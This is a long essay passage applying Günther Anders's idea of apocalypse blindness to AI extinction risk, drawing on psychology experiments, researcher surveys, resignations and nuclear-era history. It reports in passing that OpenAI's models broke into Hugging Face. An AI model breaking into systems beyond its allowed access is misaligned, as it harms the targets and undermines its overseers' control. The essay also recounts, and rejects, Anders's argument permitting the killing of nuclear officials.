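The popular idea that one victim moves us more than a million has therefore lost its best evidence. But if a photograph of one child and statistics about millions bring in equal sums, people still give no more for millions than for one. That may be sensible, since $5 buys the same amount of food whichever appeal prompts the gift. We cannot tell from donations alone whether a donor doesn't feel the difference in numbers or knows that her own gift will not change it.

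### A response that flattens

Dickert, Vastfjall and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, describe the general pattern as a declining concern for each individual life as the number of people affected rises. On the logarithmic scale that Yudkowsky cited, this becomes

*r(n) = 1 + log*<sub>10</sub> *n*

where *n* is the number of deaths and *r* is the strength of the response, with the response to one death set at 1. The table compares this with a response proportional to the deaths. Its first three rows use Anders's own scale.

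| Deaths | Proportional response | Flattening response | Flattening response per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 6 | 0.00006 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 10.9 | about 0.0000000014 |

Between the last two rows, deaths increase 80,000-fold, but the flattening response less than doubles. This illustrates Anders's claim that feeling fails to keep up with numbers. The experiments support a curve of roughly this kind but don't establish its exact shape. The table does not illustrate his more extreme claim that people feel nothing about a large enough killing, because the flattening response never falls.

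It doesn't show extinction as different in kind either. In both columns, the end of humanity is just the largest number. Representing that difference requires adding something for what is lost besides the lives of the people who die.

### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a test of whether someone sees this extra loss. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the difference between peace and the 99 percent war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because the survivors of the 99 percent war could rebuild civilisation.

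Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the 99 percent to 80, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Each participant received one of five versions at random. The study counted participants as finding extinction uniquely bad if they judged the difference between 80 and 100 percent of people dying to be worse than the difference between nobody and 80 percent dying. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among the large majority who had ranked it as the worst of the three outcomes.

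| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Any survivors eventually have a long and far happier future | 77% | 67% |

Without a prompt, then, about four people in five do not see the difference that Anders thought decisive, or do not give it much weight. The zebras are awkward for him, though. Schubert and colleagues used them because they expected people to feel less for dying zebras than for dying humans, and more participants then noticed what it means to lose a species. Anders wanted people to feel more for the victims, but in this experiment strong feeling for the victims seems to have kept them from thinking about anything else. (The sterile version was another attempt to weaken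 that feeling, and in the American sample its effect just missed significance.)

A person can also give the majority's answer without being blind to anything. Let *N* be the number of people alive and *F* the value of humanity's future, measured in present lives. The first step costs *0.8N*, and the second costs *0.2N + F*. The second is worse only if

*F > 0.6N*

With 8 billion people alive, the lost future would have to matter more than 4.8 billion deaths. Some people may have considered the future and decided that it doesn't matter that much, since people who are never born cannot miss anything. Philosophers disagree about this too. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) asks whether extinction by a superintelligence with the wrong values would be bad at all, and if so, why. According to what Torres elsewhere calls the equivalence view, extinction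 is bad only because of how it happens, for instance through pain and early death. Anyone who holds that view should agree with the majority.

The effect of the reminder suggests that many others had not thought about the future. In both countries, a few sentences doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. So short a reminder would not have had this effect if the human mind had a fixed limit. However, the reminder may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, and the happy future changed the facts of the case as well as drawing attention to them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a Practical Ethics blog post on the experiments, Schubert concludes that lay views on the subject may be relatively unstable.

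Schubert and colleagues also found that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This hints that people can see the difference by reasoning even if they do not feel it.

### Attempts to move the limit

Later research tested whether such changes of mind affect what people want done. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies run between 2022 and 2024 with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The researchers asked about extinction in general and listed advanced AI as one possible cause, along with nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. They did not test whether people judge extinction by AI differently from extinction by other causes.

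The participants considered extinction plausible. The median American put the chance of it this century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent. Of the Americans who answered a question about reducing that chance, 92 percent thought humanity could do something. But when another American sample ranked eight problems by importance, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. This ranking looks much like the knowledge without consequences that Anders described. It could also reflect a considered preference for helping people who are suffering now, a possibility that Coleman and colleagues acknowledge they did not examine closely.

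The researchers then tried to change people's priorities in two ways. In one experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them had first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million. This comparison lowered the median threshold from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But on a scale from −3 (strongly favour current problems) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the groups scored almost the same, 0.54 without the comparison and 0.64 with it.

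In the other experiment, half of 568 Americans spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. Most learned the method, with 85 percent getting at least two of three practice problems right. The training did not change their priorities (−0.69, against −0.68 for the untrained half). If anything, it made them less worried, since their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent in the untrained half.

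Small and colleagues had an even more discouraging result. They told half their participants that people give more to particular victims than to statistical ones. This made giving more consistent, but only because gifts to the little girl fell from $2.83 to $1.36, while gifts to statistical victims hardly changed. Since the basic effect failed to replicate, this result needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

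Researchers have had some success with a technique called unit asking. They first ask people what they would do for one individual in need, then what they would do for the whole group. According to *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, this made people more motivated to help the group only when the individual belonged to it.

All of these experiments were short exercises in comparing or calculating, which are clearly no substitute for the sustained effort Anders wanted people to make to picture and feel the effects of their own acts. None of the experiments tried that, so his hope remains untested.

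Some evidence suggests that the limit varies from person to person. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that concern weakened as the number of victims grew, but only among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists. Perhaps caring about a subject increases how much a person can feel about it. Or perhaps people who can feel for many animals are the ones who become environmentalists, in which case the finding would not help a teacher.

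The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne suggested in 2011 that people impose part of the limit on themselves. In their experiments, people felt less for many victims than for one only when they expected someone to ask them for help. This resembles Anders's fable of Mrs Glü, who stays at the top of the tower because she would despair at the bottom. If Cameron and Payne are right, people hold back their feelings because they fear the consequences of having them, and a modest, definite request might do more good than an exercise in imagination. But so many results in this field have failed to replicate that theirs is best treated as tentative.

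### From weak feeling to catastrophe

The experiments reasonably support the claim that concern, as measured by money and ratings, grows much more slowly than the number of lives at stake. But Anders's argument also requires that people take part in catastrophes because they feel too little about them, and none of these experiments tested that. The participants chose how much to help strangers or ranked disasters, and nothing they did could hurt anyone. Most people who ignore a famine appeal would never cause a famine, even if they feel nothing about the one in the appeal.

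Schubert and colleagues came closest to connecting what people think about extinction with what they do about it. They put the basic question to a small group of people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, and 24 of the 28 who had ranked extinction as the worst outcome found it uniquely bad. So people who see extinction as different in kind are more likely to want to work against it, or at least to say so. But the researchers recruited participants through a newsletter and social media groups where arguments like Parfit's are common, so participants may have learned this answer after joining. Their answers also don't show how strongly they felt.

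Orders, rivalry and pay certainly contribute to catastrophe. A weak response to large death tolls remains only a plausible contributor unless researchers find that the people whose concern levels off most as the numbers rise are also the most willing to do dangerous work.

### Numbers that nobody feels

Because Slovic does not expect people to learn to feel for millions, he concludes that societies must rely on moral argument, and on laws and institutions that compel a proper response. He admits that the 1948 Genocide Convention, which was meant to compel such a response, has not worked. For weeks in 1994, American officials avoided calling the killings in Rwanda genocide, partly because they feared the word would oblige them to act. An institution can fail for the same reasons as an individual conscience if it depends on somebody being willing to recognise a disaster.

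Other institutions require less imagination from the people who run them. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide that pass near the Earth, any of which could threaten civilisation. By 2011 it had found them, though few people worry much about asteroids. Imagination played some part, because in 1994 astronomers had watched pieces of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. The search was also cheap, and no industry depended on asteroids for income. A government that wanted to restrain AI companies would face much more resistance.

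Regulators can also avoid flattening by using a fixed value for each life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a measure that reduced their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the measure would save one of them on average. A regulator who values every life at $10 million is using the proportional column of the table, without needing to feel anything about the hundred-thousandth death. For 8 billion people the total is $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. At that value, a measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth up to $80 billion, even without counting the lost future. The regulator would have difficulty showing that the measure had that effect, since nobody can measure such a small change in the danger from AI.

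The public seems to prefer leaving the matter to institutions. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans who could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction, and participants rated governments at 5.78 out of 7, companies at 4.87 and typical individual citizens at 3.04. Anders would have recognised the competence-craze, the habit of leaving one's fear to the responsible department. But the participants may have been right about who has the power to inspect or close a laboratory, and citizens without that power can still vote for a government that will use it.

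## Do the people who build AI see the danger?

Anders did not exempt the people who built the bomb from apocalypse blindness. Many of the people who build AI now say publicly that it could end humanity, and they keep building it. Their statements alone do not refute him, because by blindness he did not mean ignorance. We also have to ask what they feel and why they continue.

### What the heads of the companies say

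Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given one of the best-known estimates. In an interview quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. His figure includes harm done by people and governments using AI, and a catastrophe on that scale might leave many survivors, so it is not an estimate of the chance of extinction, although it is often listed as one.

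It is harder to tell whether Sam Altman of OpenAI sees the danger. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, he said he expected the arrival of superhuman AI to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world", according to ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. A break-in at one company is small enough for anyone to feel, so we can't tell from Altman's reaction whether he feels anything comparable about extinction.

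Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains his reasons most fully in *An Alien Mind*. He recalls a night in 2023 when he and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to take in that they would live to see machines smarter than themselves. He now believes that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. But he thinks a company has to be at the frontier to influence what happens there, and that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other AI.

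Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls the argument about defence circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument is not quite circular, since a defender may need a comparable system if rivals are going to build one anyway. But each company's defence then looks like a threat to the others, and none of them has a reason to stop first. Pachocki sees this problem. He writes that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", and he hopes companies will slow down voluntarily.

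### Letters and resignations

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about the dangers of AI, among which they listed human extinction. They wanted companies to stop making employees promise not to criticise them, to set up an anonymous way to report dangers, and not to punish people who went public when other routes had failed. They did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Until that spring, OpenAI had told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned if they did not sign a promise not to criticise the company. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

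Some later warnings were more personal. In January 2025 Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026.

By July 2026, far more employees were willing to speak, and most of them gave their names. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a statement whose signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Amodei and Pachocki signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on 28 July, has 1,134 signatories,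 267 of them anonymous.

Seventy of them added comments, which are the best evidence of how builders feel. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that he was "personally quite scared of the pace of progress". David Clyde, who trains models at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, with no known way to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Others who signed were much calmer, so we can't infer much from a signature about how frightened somebody was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes the most likely.

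Jacob Coxon signed too, and resigned six weeks later. Unlike most of the researchers who had left with public warnings, he had worked on making models more capable. In TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he says he definitely regrets this work and that it "takes some time to fully internalize emotionally" that everything may go wrong. On this account, he knew about the danger first, felt it later, and then acted, which is the order Anders would have expected.

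But Coxon also learned new facts in those years. He mentions AI's rapid progress in mathematics and the attack on Hugging Face, which made the loss of control seem plausible to him. We can't tell whether he left because he finally felt an old danger or because he had good reason to think it had grown. Like Eatherly, he also described his feelings after becoming famous for them.

### Surveys of researchers

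The people who sign letters or resign are not a random sample. The newest large survey to ask AI researchers for a probability is still one that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at major conferences or in journals. One version of the question asked how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered it, and their median estimate was 5 percent. The mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures. These answers are three years old and the field changes quickly, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November, still uses them as its human benchmark.

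Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of the questions took the viewpoint of people already worried about existential risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the survey asked about such outcomes in four ways, and that the median answer was 5 percent for three and 10 percent for the fourth. The result therefore does not depend on one wording, but Dietterich's objection applies to all four versions, because each puts something like extinction into the respondent's mind.

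O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided this by letting people answer in their own words. In the summer of 2024 they asked 4,260 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 percent. Asked about AI overall, 87 percent said its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

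Different people answered the two surveys, so nobody can tell from the results how many researchers both give humanity a 5 percent chance of ruin and worry most about fake news. A researcher who held both views would be a good example of apocalypse blindness, although somebody might also reasonably worry most about a harm that is already happening. Asking the same people both questions would help. Even then, we would learn more about academic researchers than about the companies, because 77 percent of O'Donovan's respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

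### The scientists who warned in 1945

Anders's claim that nobody is immune does not fit some of the bomb's makers well. In June 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had developed the reactors that made plutonium, sent a report to the government. James Franck, a German physicist and Nobel laureate, chaired the group. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of an agreement to prevent one. It proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island before foreign observers. Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

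Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman, which seventy Chicago scientists signed in July. It asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility. It warned of "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". The petition went through official channels and never reached Truman.

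These scientists saw the danger eleven years before the H-bomb essay, and before the first bomb fell. Szilard's word "unimaginable" suggests that they had not closed the Promethean gap. But they had worked out what governments would do once several had the weapon, and this was enough to make them object. Franck's committee relied mainly on political reasoning, so its report is evidence that calculation can reveal a catastrophe as well as hide it.

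The laboratory they worked in may also have mattered. Chicago had finished most of its share of the project by 1945, while Los Alamos was hurrying to get the weapon ready. The scientists in both places had the same human faculties, but those in Chicago had more time to think about the result. This supports Anders's account of co-agents, who each attend to one step, more than his claim that human imagination has fixed limits. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks making a similar point about AI companies: "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior employees see more of the whole project, although they also have more power to stop it.

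### Eatherly, the Chicago scientists and Coxon

| | Eatherly | The Chicago scientists | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge beforehand | The bomb would destroy a large area | How the bomb worked, and the likely arms race | AI might kill everyone, with no agreed odds |
| Freedom to leave | Under orders in wartime | Civilians, but bound by secrecy | Could resign at any time |
| Contribution | One weather report | Years of work on reactors and plutonium | Three years of training models |
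| Response of employer | Discharge in 1947, later treatment in a veterans' hospital | The army classified the petition | Senior colleagues agreed with him publicly |
| Response of public | Some saw a martyr, others a fraud | None at the time, because of secrecy | Alarm from politicians, mockery from some journalists |

Eatherly had to repent of something he had already done. An engineer who has publicly put the chance of extinction above 10 percent is in a different moral position, because he could not later claim that he had not foreseen it. "Guiltlessly guilty" would not describe him, but it would still fit employees who have never thought about the danger. Coxon told TIME that OpenAI had more such employees than Anthropic.

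AI researchers are also freer to leave than Eatherly was. Eatherly would have faced a court martial if he had refused to fly, whereas Coxon mainly gave up the Anthropic shares he was about to receive. Coxon kept his stake in OpenAI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

A single resignation may not slow a company much, and it may matter less as companies automate their research. Kahn reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, so agents did about three quarters of the work. Anders hoped that people would refuse to take part, but a company that relies on agents needs fewer people to agree. However, it also matters more if the people who still decide what the agents work on refuse.

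Doctors treated Eatherly's distress as an illness, while Coxon's colleagues confirmed what he said. Some of the press was less kind to him, and Gizmodo mocked him in the headline *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Yet his colleagues' agreement may be easier for an employer to live with than a scandal. Coxon says people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, and a danger that colleagues discuss every week can become an ordinary part of the job.

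### Other reasons for staying

Blindness is only one possible reason somebody who fears AI would continue to build it. Marks, quoted in Common Dreams, says developers continue because of "commercial incentives" and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. The signatories of the July statement likewise said that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

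The belief that a careful builder is better than a careless one can be stated exactly. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe if the careful builder gets there first and *r* the chance if the careless one does. Let *s* be how much the careful builder's presence in the race raises the chance that a careful builder wins, and *a* the danger it adds by making everyone hurry. Taking part makes the world safer only if

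*s(r − c) > a*

Suppose *r* is 20 percent, *c* is 10 percent and *s* is 0.3. The careful builder removes 3 percentage points of risk, but does more harm than good if the faster race adds more than that. The argument also requires *c* to be well below *r*. If no laboratory knows how to align a superintelligence, as Pachocki and Hubinger both suggest, *c* may be close to *r*. With *c* at 18 percent, the benefit falls to 0.6 points. Nobody knows the real numbers, so a builder can get this calculation wrong without being blind to the danger.

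Many builders also disagree about the odds. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). He profits from the chips but may well believe what he says. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many experts in machine learning know little about the main ideas of AI safety, so some of them may be uninformed rather than blind.

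### Telling the reasons apart

If competition is the main reason builders carry on, they should slow down once an agreement lets them check that their rivals are slowing down too. The atomic bomb offers a partial test. Szilard helped start the American project because he feared a German bomb. At the end of 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had given up on building one, and he left Los Alamos. Hardly anyone followed him, even after Germany surrendered. Rotblat later recalled that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity, and that some feared for their careers. Others wanted to end the war with Japan, but the race with Germany could no longer explain their work.

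If money matters most, frightened employees would tend to leave soon after they receive their shares. Coxon left before receiving his, but he is one person. Employees who believe careful people should build AI would move to whichever company they think is safest, as some have. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. His move suggests he took the danger seriously enough to change employers but still thought it right to help build AI.

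Coxon's account of the colleagues who stayed is harder to classify. He describes an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race will happen and try to do their own part safely. They closely resemble Anders's conscientious co-agent, except that they know where the work may lead. They may also be right that leaving would change nothing. To test whether blindness explains why people stay, researchers could ask employees in confidence how likely they think extinction is, what they believe their departure would achieve and how much money they would lose, and then follow them for several years. Blindness would be the most likely explanation for those who thought extinction was likely, believed that leaving would help, could afford to go, and stayed without being able to say why.

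## How the public received the nuclear warnings and the AI warnings

Builders who warn about their own work need other people to listen, but Anders expected most people not to. He thought the public was as blind to the danger as the generals were. His own career offers some evidence on whether people listen, since he repeated much the same message for more than thirty years while his audience grew, shrank and grew again.

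### Anders and his audience

Anders first found an audience for his warnings about the bomb in 1958, when the West German government wanted nuclear weapons for its new army. According to Pollmann's *The Second Death*, one and a half million people joined months of protest under the slogan "Fight the Nuclear Death". Students in West Berlin made Anders almost an icon. He told Hannah Arendt, with some astonishment, that as a "so-called nuclear moral expert" he was supposed to deliver nothing but exclamation points. He also tried to start a committee in Vienna, where he lived, but failed.

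Even a friend tired of the subject and told Anders that he had let "one nuclear idée fixe" take over his life. Anders conceded that the question of whether the world would continue had no depth, and spoke of the "banality of the apocalypse". This is a difficulty for anyone who warns of extinction, because newspapers need new material and there is little new to say about extinction from one year to the next.

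Academic philosophers thought Anders's 1956 book lacked precision, and other readers dismissed him as an alarmist, according to Political Theology Network. Traverso, in *Auschwitz and Hiroshima*, calls him an "isolated and unheard Cassandra", which is too strong for the late 1950s but fits much of the 1960s. A chronicle of the 1960s protest movement mentions him only eight times in about 2,000 pages, according to Dries (2019) in *Günther Anders und die 68er-Bewegung*. Student rebels knew him mainly as a critic of the bomb, and they preferred Herbert Marcuse's hopes of liberation to his theory that technology had taken over history.

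Dries also retells a story in which Anders asked Theodor Adorno to replace him as a speaker at a peace march. Adorno replied that he did not run behind any flag. Anders told him to run in front of it, and Adorno hung up. In 1983 the city of Frankfurt gave Anders its Theodor W. Adorno Prize, although Adorno had helped to end Anders's university career. Austria had already awarded Anders a state prize in 1979.

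Interest in Anders has tended to follow disasters. Costello dates the latest revival to the mid-2000s and says it grew after the reactor accident at Fukushima in 2011. Among English-language readers, interest has been greatest in the 2020s, when his main book was translated, and Dawsey now finds him "increasingly ubiquitous" in public debate.

### The quarrel over violence

In 1983 two young activists invited Anders to a candlelight march. He refused and called the plan "counterrevolutionary". He thought such ceremonies left the marchers pleased with themselves without hindering anyone building missiles.

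After the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, Anders went much further. In *State of Emergency and Self-Defense*, an interview with himself, Anders (1986) rejected the label "pacifist". He argued that governments with nuclear weapons and reactors were threatening everyone's life, that this created a state of emergency, and that people in an emergency may defend themselves. Dries quotes his resulting commandment, which permits, and perhaps requires, people to kill those who are prepared to kill humanity. According to Costello, Anders's targets had shifted from the roads leading to nuclear sites, to the installations, and finally to the people responsible for them.

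Political violence was a real threat in West Germany at the time. In July 1986 the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group, murdered Karl Heinz Beckurts, a nuclear physicist and Siemens director, along with his driver. *Gewalt* (Anders, 1987) contains an interview on violence and replies from well-known people. One of the fiercest critics was Horst Mahler, a founder of the Red Army Faction who had by then renounced terrorism and later became a neo-Nazi. He wrote that Anders would have been a prophet if he had said this in 1970, and called him a "desk murderer".

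Some scholars have been kinder to Anders. Costello reports that Eckhard Wittulski called the reactions "Pavlovian", because both supporters and opponents responded to the word "violence" and ignored the reasoning. Dries reads the call partly as an exercise in recognising the machinery of destruction. But it is reasonable to take literally a sentence that permits people to kill, and Anders said in his last interview, in 1992, that he took nothing back.

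Anders's argument for violence fails. Self-defence justifies force against an attacker when force is needed to stop the attack, but murdering a reactor's manager would not stop the reactor, because the company would appoint another manager. Other methods had achieved some success. Austrians voted in 1978 not to open their only nuclear power station, and protesters at Wyhl in West Germany prevented a reactor there. Anders gave these successes little weight. In 1986 he took the Viennese who refused to believe that their lettuce was radioactive as proof that people remained blind to the danger, although Costello cites later research showing that Chernobyl changed public opinion for years and well beyond the affected region. Anders turned to violence partly because he wrongly thought his side had persuaded nobody.

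### Nuclear alarm and habit

In a Gallup poll of August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the use of the atomic bomb on Japanese cities, and the following month 69 percent thought it a good thing that scientists had developed it. Scientists from the bomb project then campaigned for international control, warning audiences that cities would be destroyed and that no defence existed. By 1947 the share who considered the bomb a good thing had fallen to 55 percent.

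Yet most people got used to the danger. In a 1946 study of American opinion, Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart found that most people saw a real danger of atomic bombs falling on the United States, but far fewer said they worried much about it. Some were content to leave the problem to the government. Anders later called this attitude the competence-craze, though trusting the government to negotiate was not obviously foolish in 1946. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, criticised the campaign in 1951 as an attempt to "frighten men into rationality". Many Americans who feared a nuclear attack wanted their country to have more bombs, and the historian Paul Boyer thought the fear left by the campaign had fed anti-communism.

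Fallout revived public alarm after the Castle Bravo test of 1954. People found fallout easier to fear than the end of the world, because parents could ask whether there was strontium in the milk. In St. Louis, scientists collected baby teeth and measured the strontium in them. In a 1957 Gallup poll, 63 percent of Americans said the United States should stop testing if every other country, including the Soviet Union, did the same. The Senate approved the test-ban treaty in 1963 by 80 votes to 19.

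Nuclear war then almost disappeared as a public concern. Boyer reports that 64 percent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1964. Some of the relief was reasonable, since the superpowers had survived the Cuban missile crisis and begun to make agreements. But nuclear tests continued underground, out of sight, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and 1986.

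Opposition to nuclear arms also did not necessarily determine how people voted. Costello cites polls from the late 1950s in which most West Germans rejected nuclear arms, and one respondent called them "the greatest danger that ever existed". Yet in September 1957 voters gave Adenauer, who wanted the arms, the only absolute majority in the history of the Federal Republic.

The largest protests came in the early 1980s, after NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe and Ronald Reagan increased military spending. On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched in New York, and polls that year found that roughly seven in ten Americans supported a freeze on new nuclear weapons. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film that showed a nuclear attack on Kansas in detail. William Adams and colleagues polled people before and after the broadcast and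 found hardly any change in political opinions. This result would have disappointed Anders, although many viewers may already have been worried before they saw the film.

The historian Lawrence Wittner, whom Costello discusses, argues that leaders responded to the protests but rarely admitted it because they did not want to look weak. The 1987 treaty that removed medium-range missiles from Europe owed at least as much to Mikhail Gorbachev as to the protests, but the test ban is hard to explain without the public's fear of fallout.

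### AI from 2023 to 2025

Alarm about AI first became widespread in the spring of 2023. An open letter in March called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the one-sentence statement followed in May. In a YouGov poll that April, 46 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In November the British government brought 28 countries, including China, to a summit at Bletchley Park, where they agreed that AI might cause "catastrophic" harm.

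The reaction was quick, and "doomer" became a common insult for people who warned of extinction. In September 2024 the governor of California vetoed a bill that would have required developers to guard against catastrophes caused by their largest models. In February 2025 US Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". YouGov repeated its question that summer and found 43 percent concerned, slightly fewer than two years earlier, although the systems had become far more capable.

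In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They argued that any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, because nobody knows how to align one. They wanted a worldwide ban under which nobody could own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without inspectors monitoring them.

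Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well, but reviewers disagreed sharply. David Shariatmadari took its argument seriously in the *Guardian*, while Jacob Aron called the case superficially appealing but fatally flawed in *New Scientist*. Stephen Marche mocked its style in the *New York Times*, and the *Atlantic* ran Adam Becker's criticism under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying". Critics had also complained about Anders's style and called him an alarmist. But Anders told readers he was exaggerating on purpose, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mean their title literally. It is therefore fair to ask them for evidence of each step in their argument.

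### The alarm of 2026

Earlier resignations over safety had mostly interested other researchers, but Jacob Coxon's, in September 2026, reached the general public. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces his post with a count of 169 million views. *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's results in mathematics had made people more receptive than they were to earlier warnings. This explanation fits the dates, and Lambert had no reason to flatter the people giving the warnings, since he considers the chance of extinction too small to be worth discussing.

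Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) also reports that suspicion quickly followed. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the affair a "psy op". The researcher Parker Thayer pointed out that accounts linked to AI safety groups had spread the post in its first minutes, and that some of the groups' funders had also invested in Anthropic. Lambert agrees that Coxon coordinated the announcement with a newspaper and probably asked campaigners for help, but considers this normal for somebody who wants attention.

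Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, repeats the charge of distraction. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that several heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey, newer than the 2023 one, of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. More than half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control at 10 percent or more. This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, though they may still find it useful.

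The public was more worried by September 2026 than it had been in 2023. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. YouGov's earlier figure was 46 percent. Its question was worded differently, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the change is large. In October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reported that 64 percent held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow.

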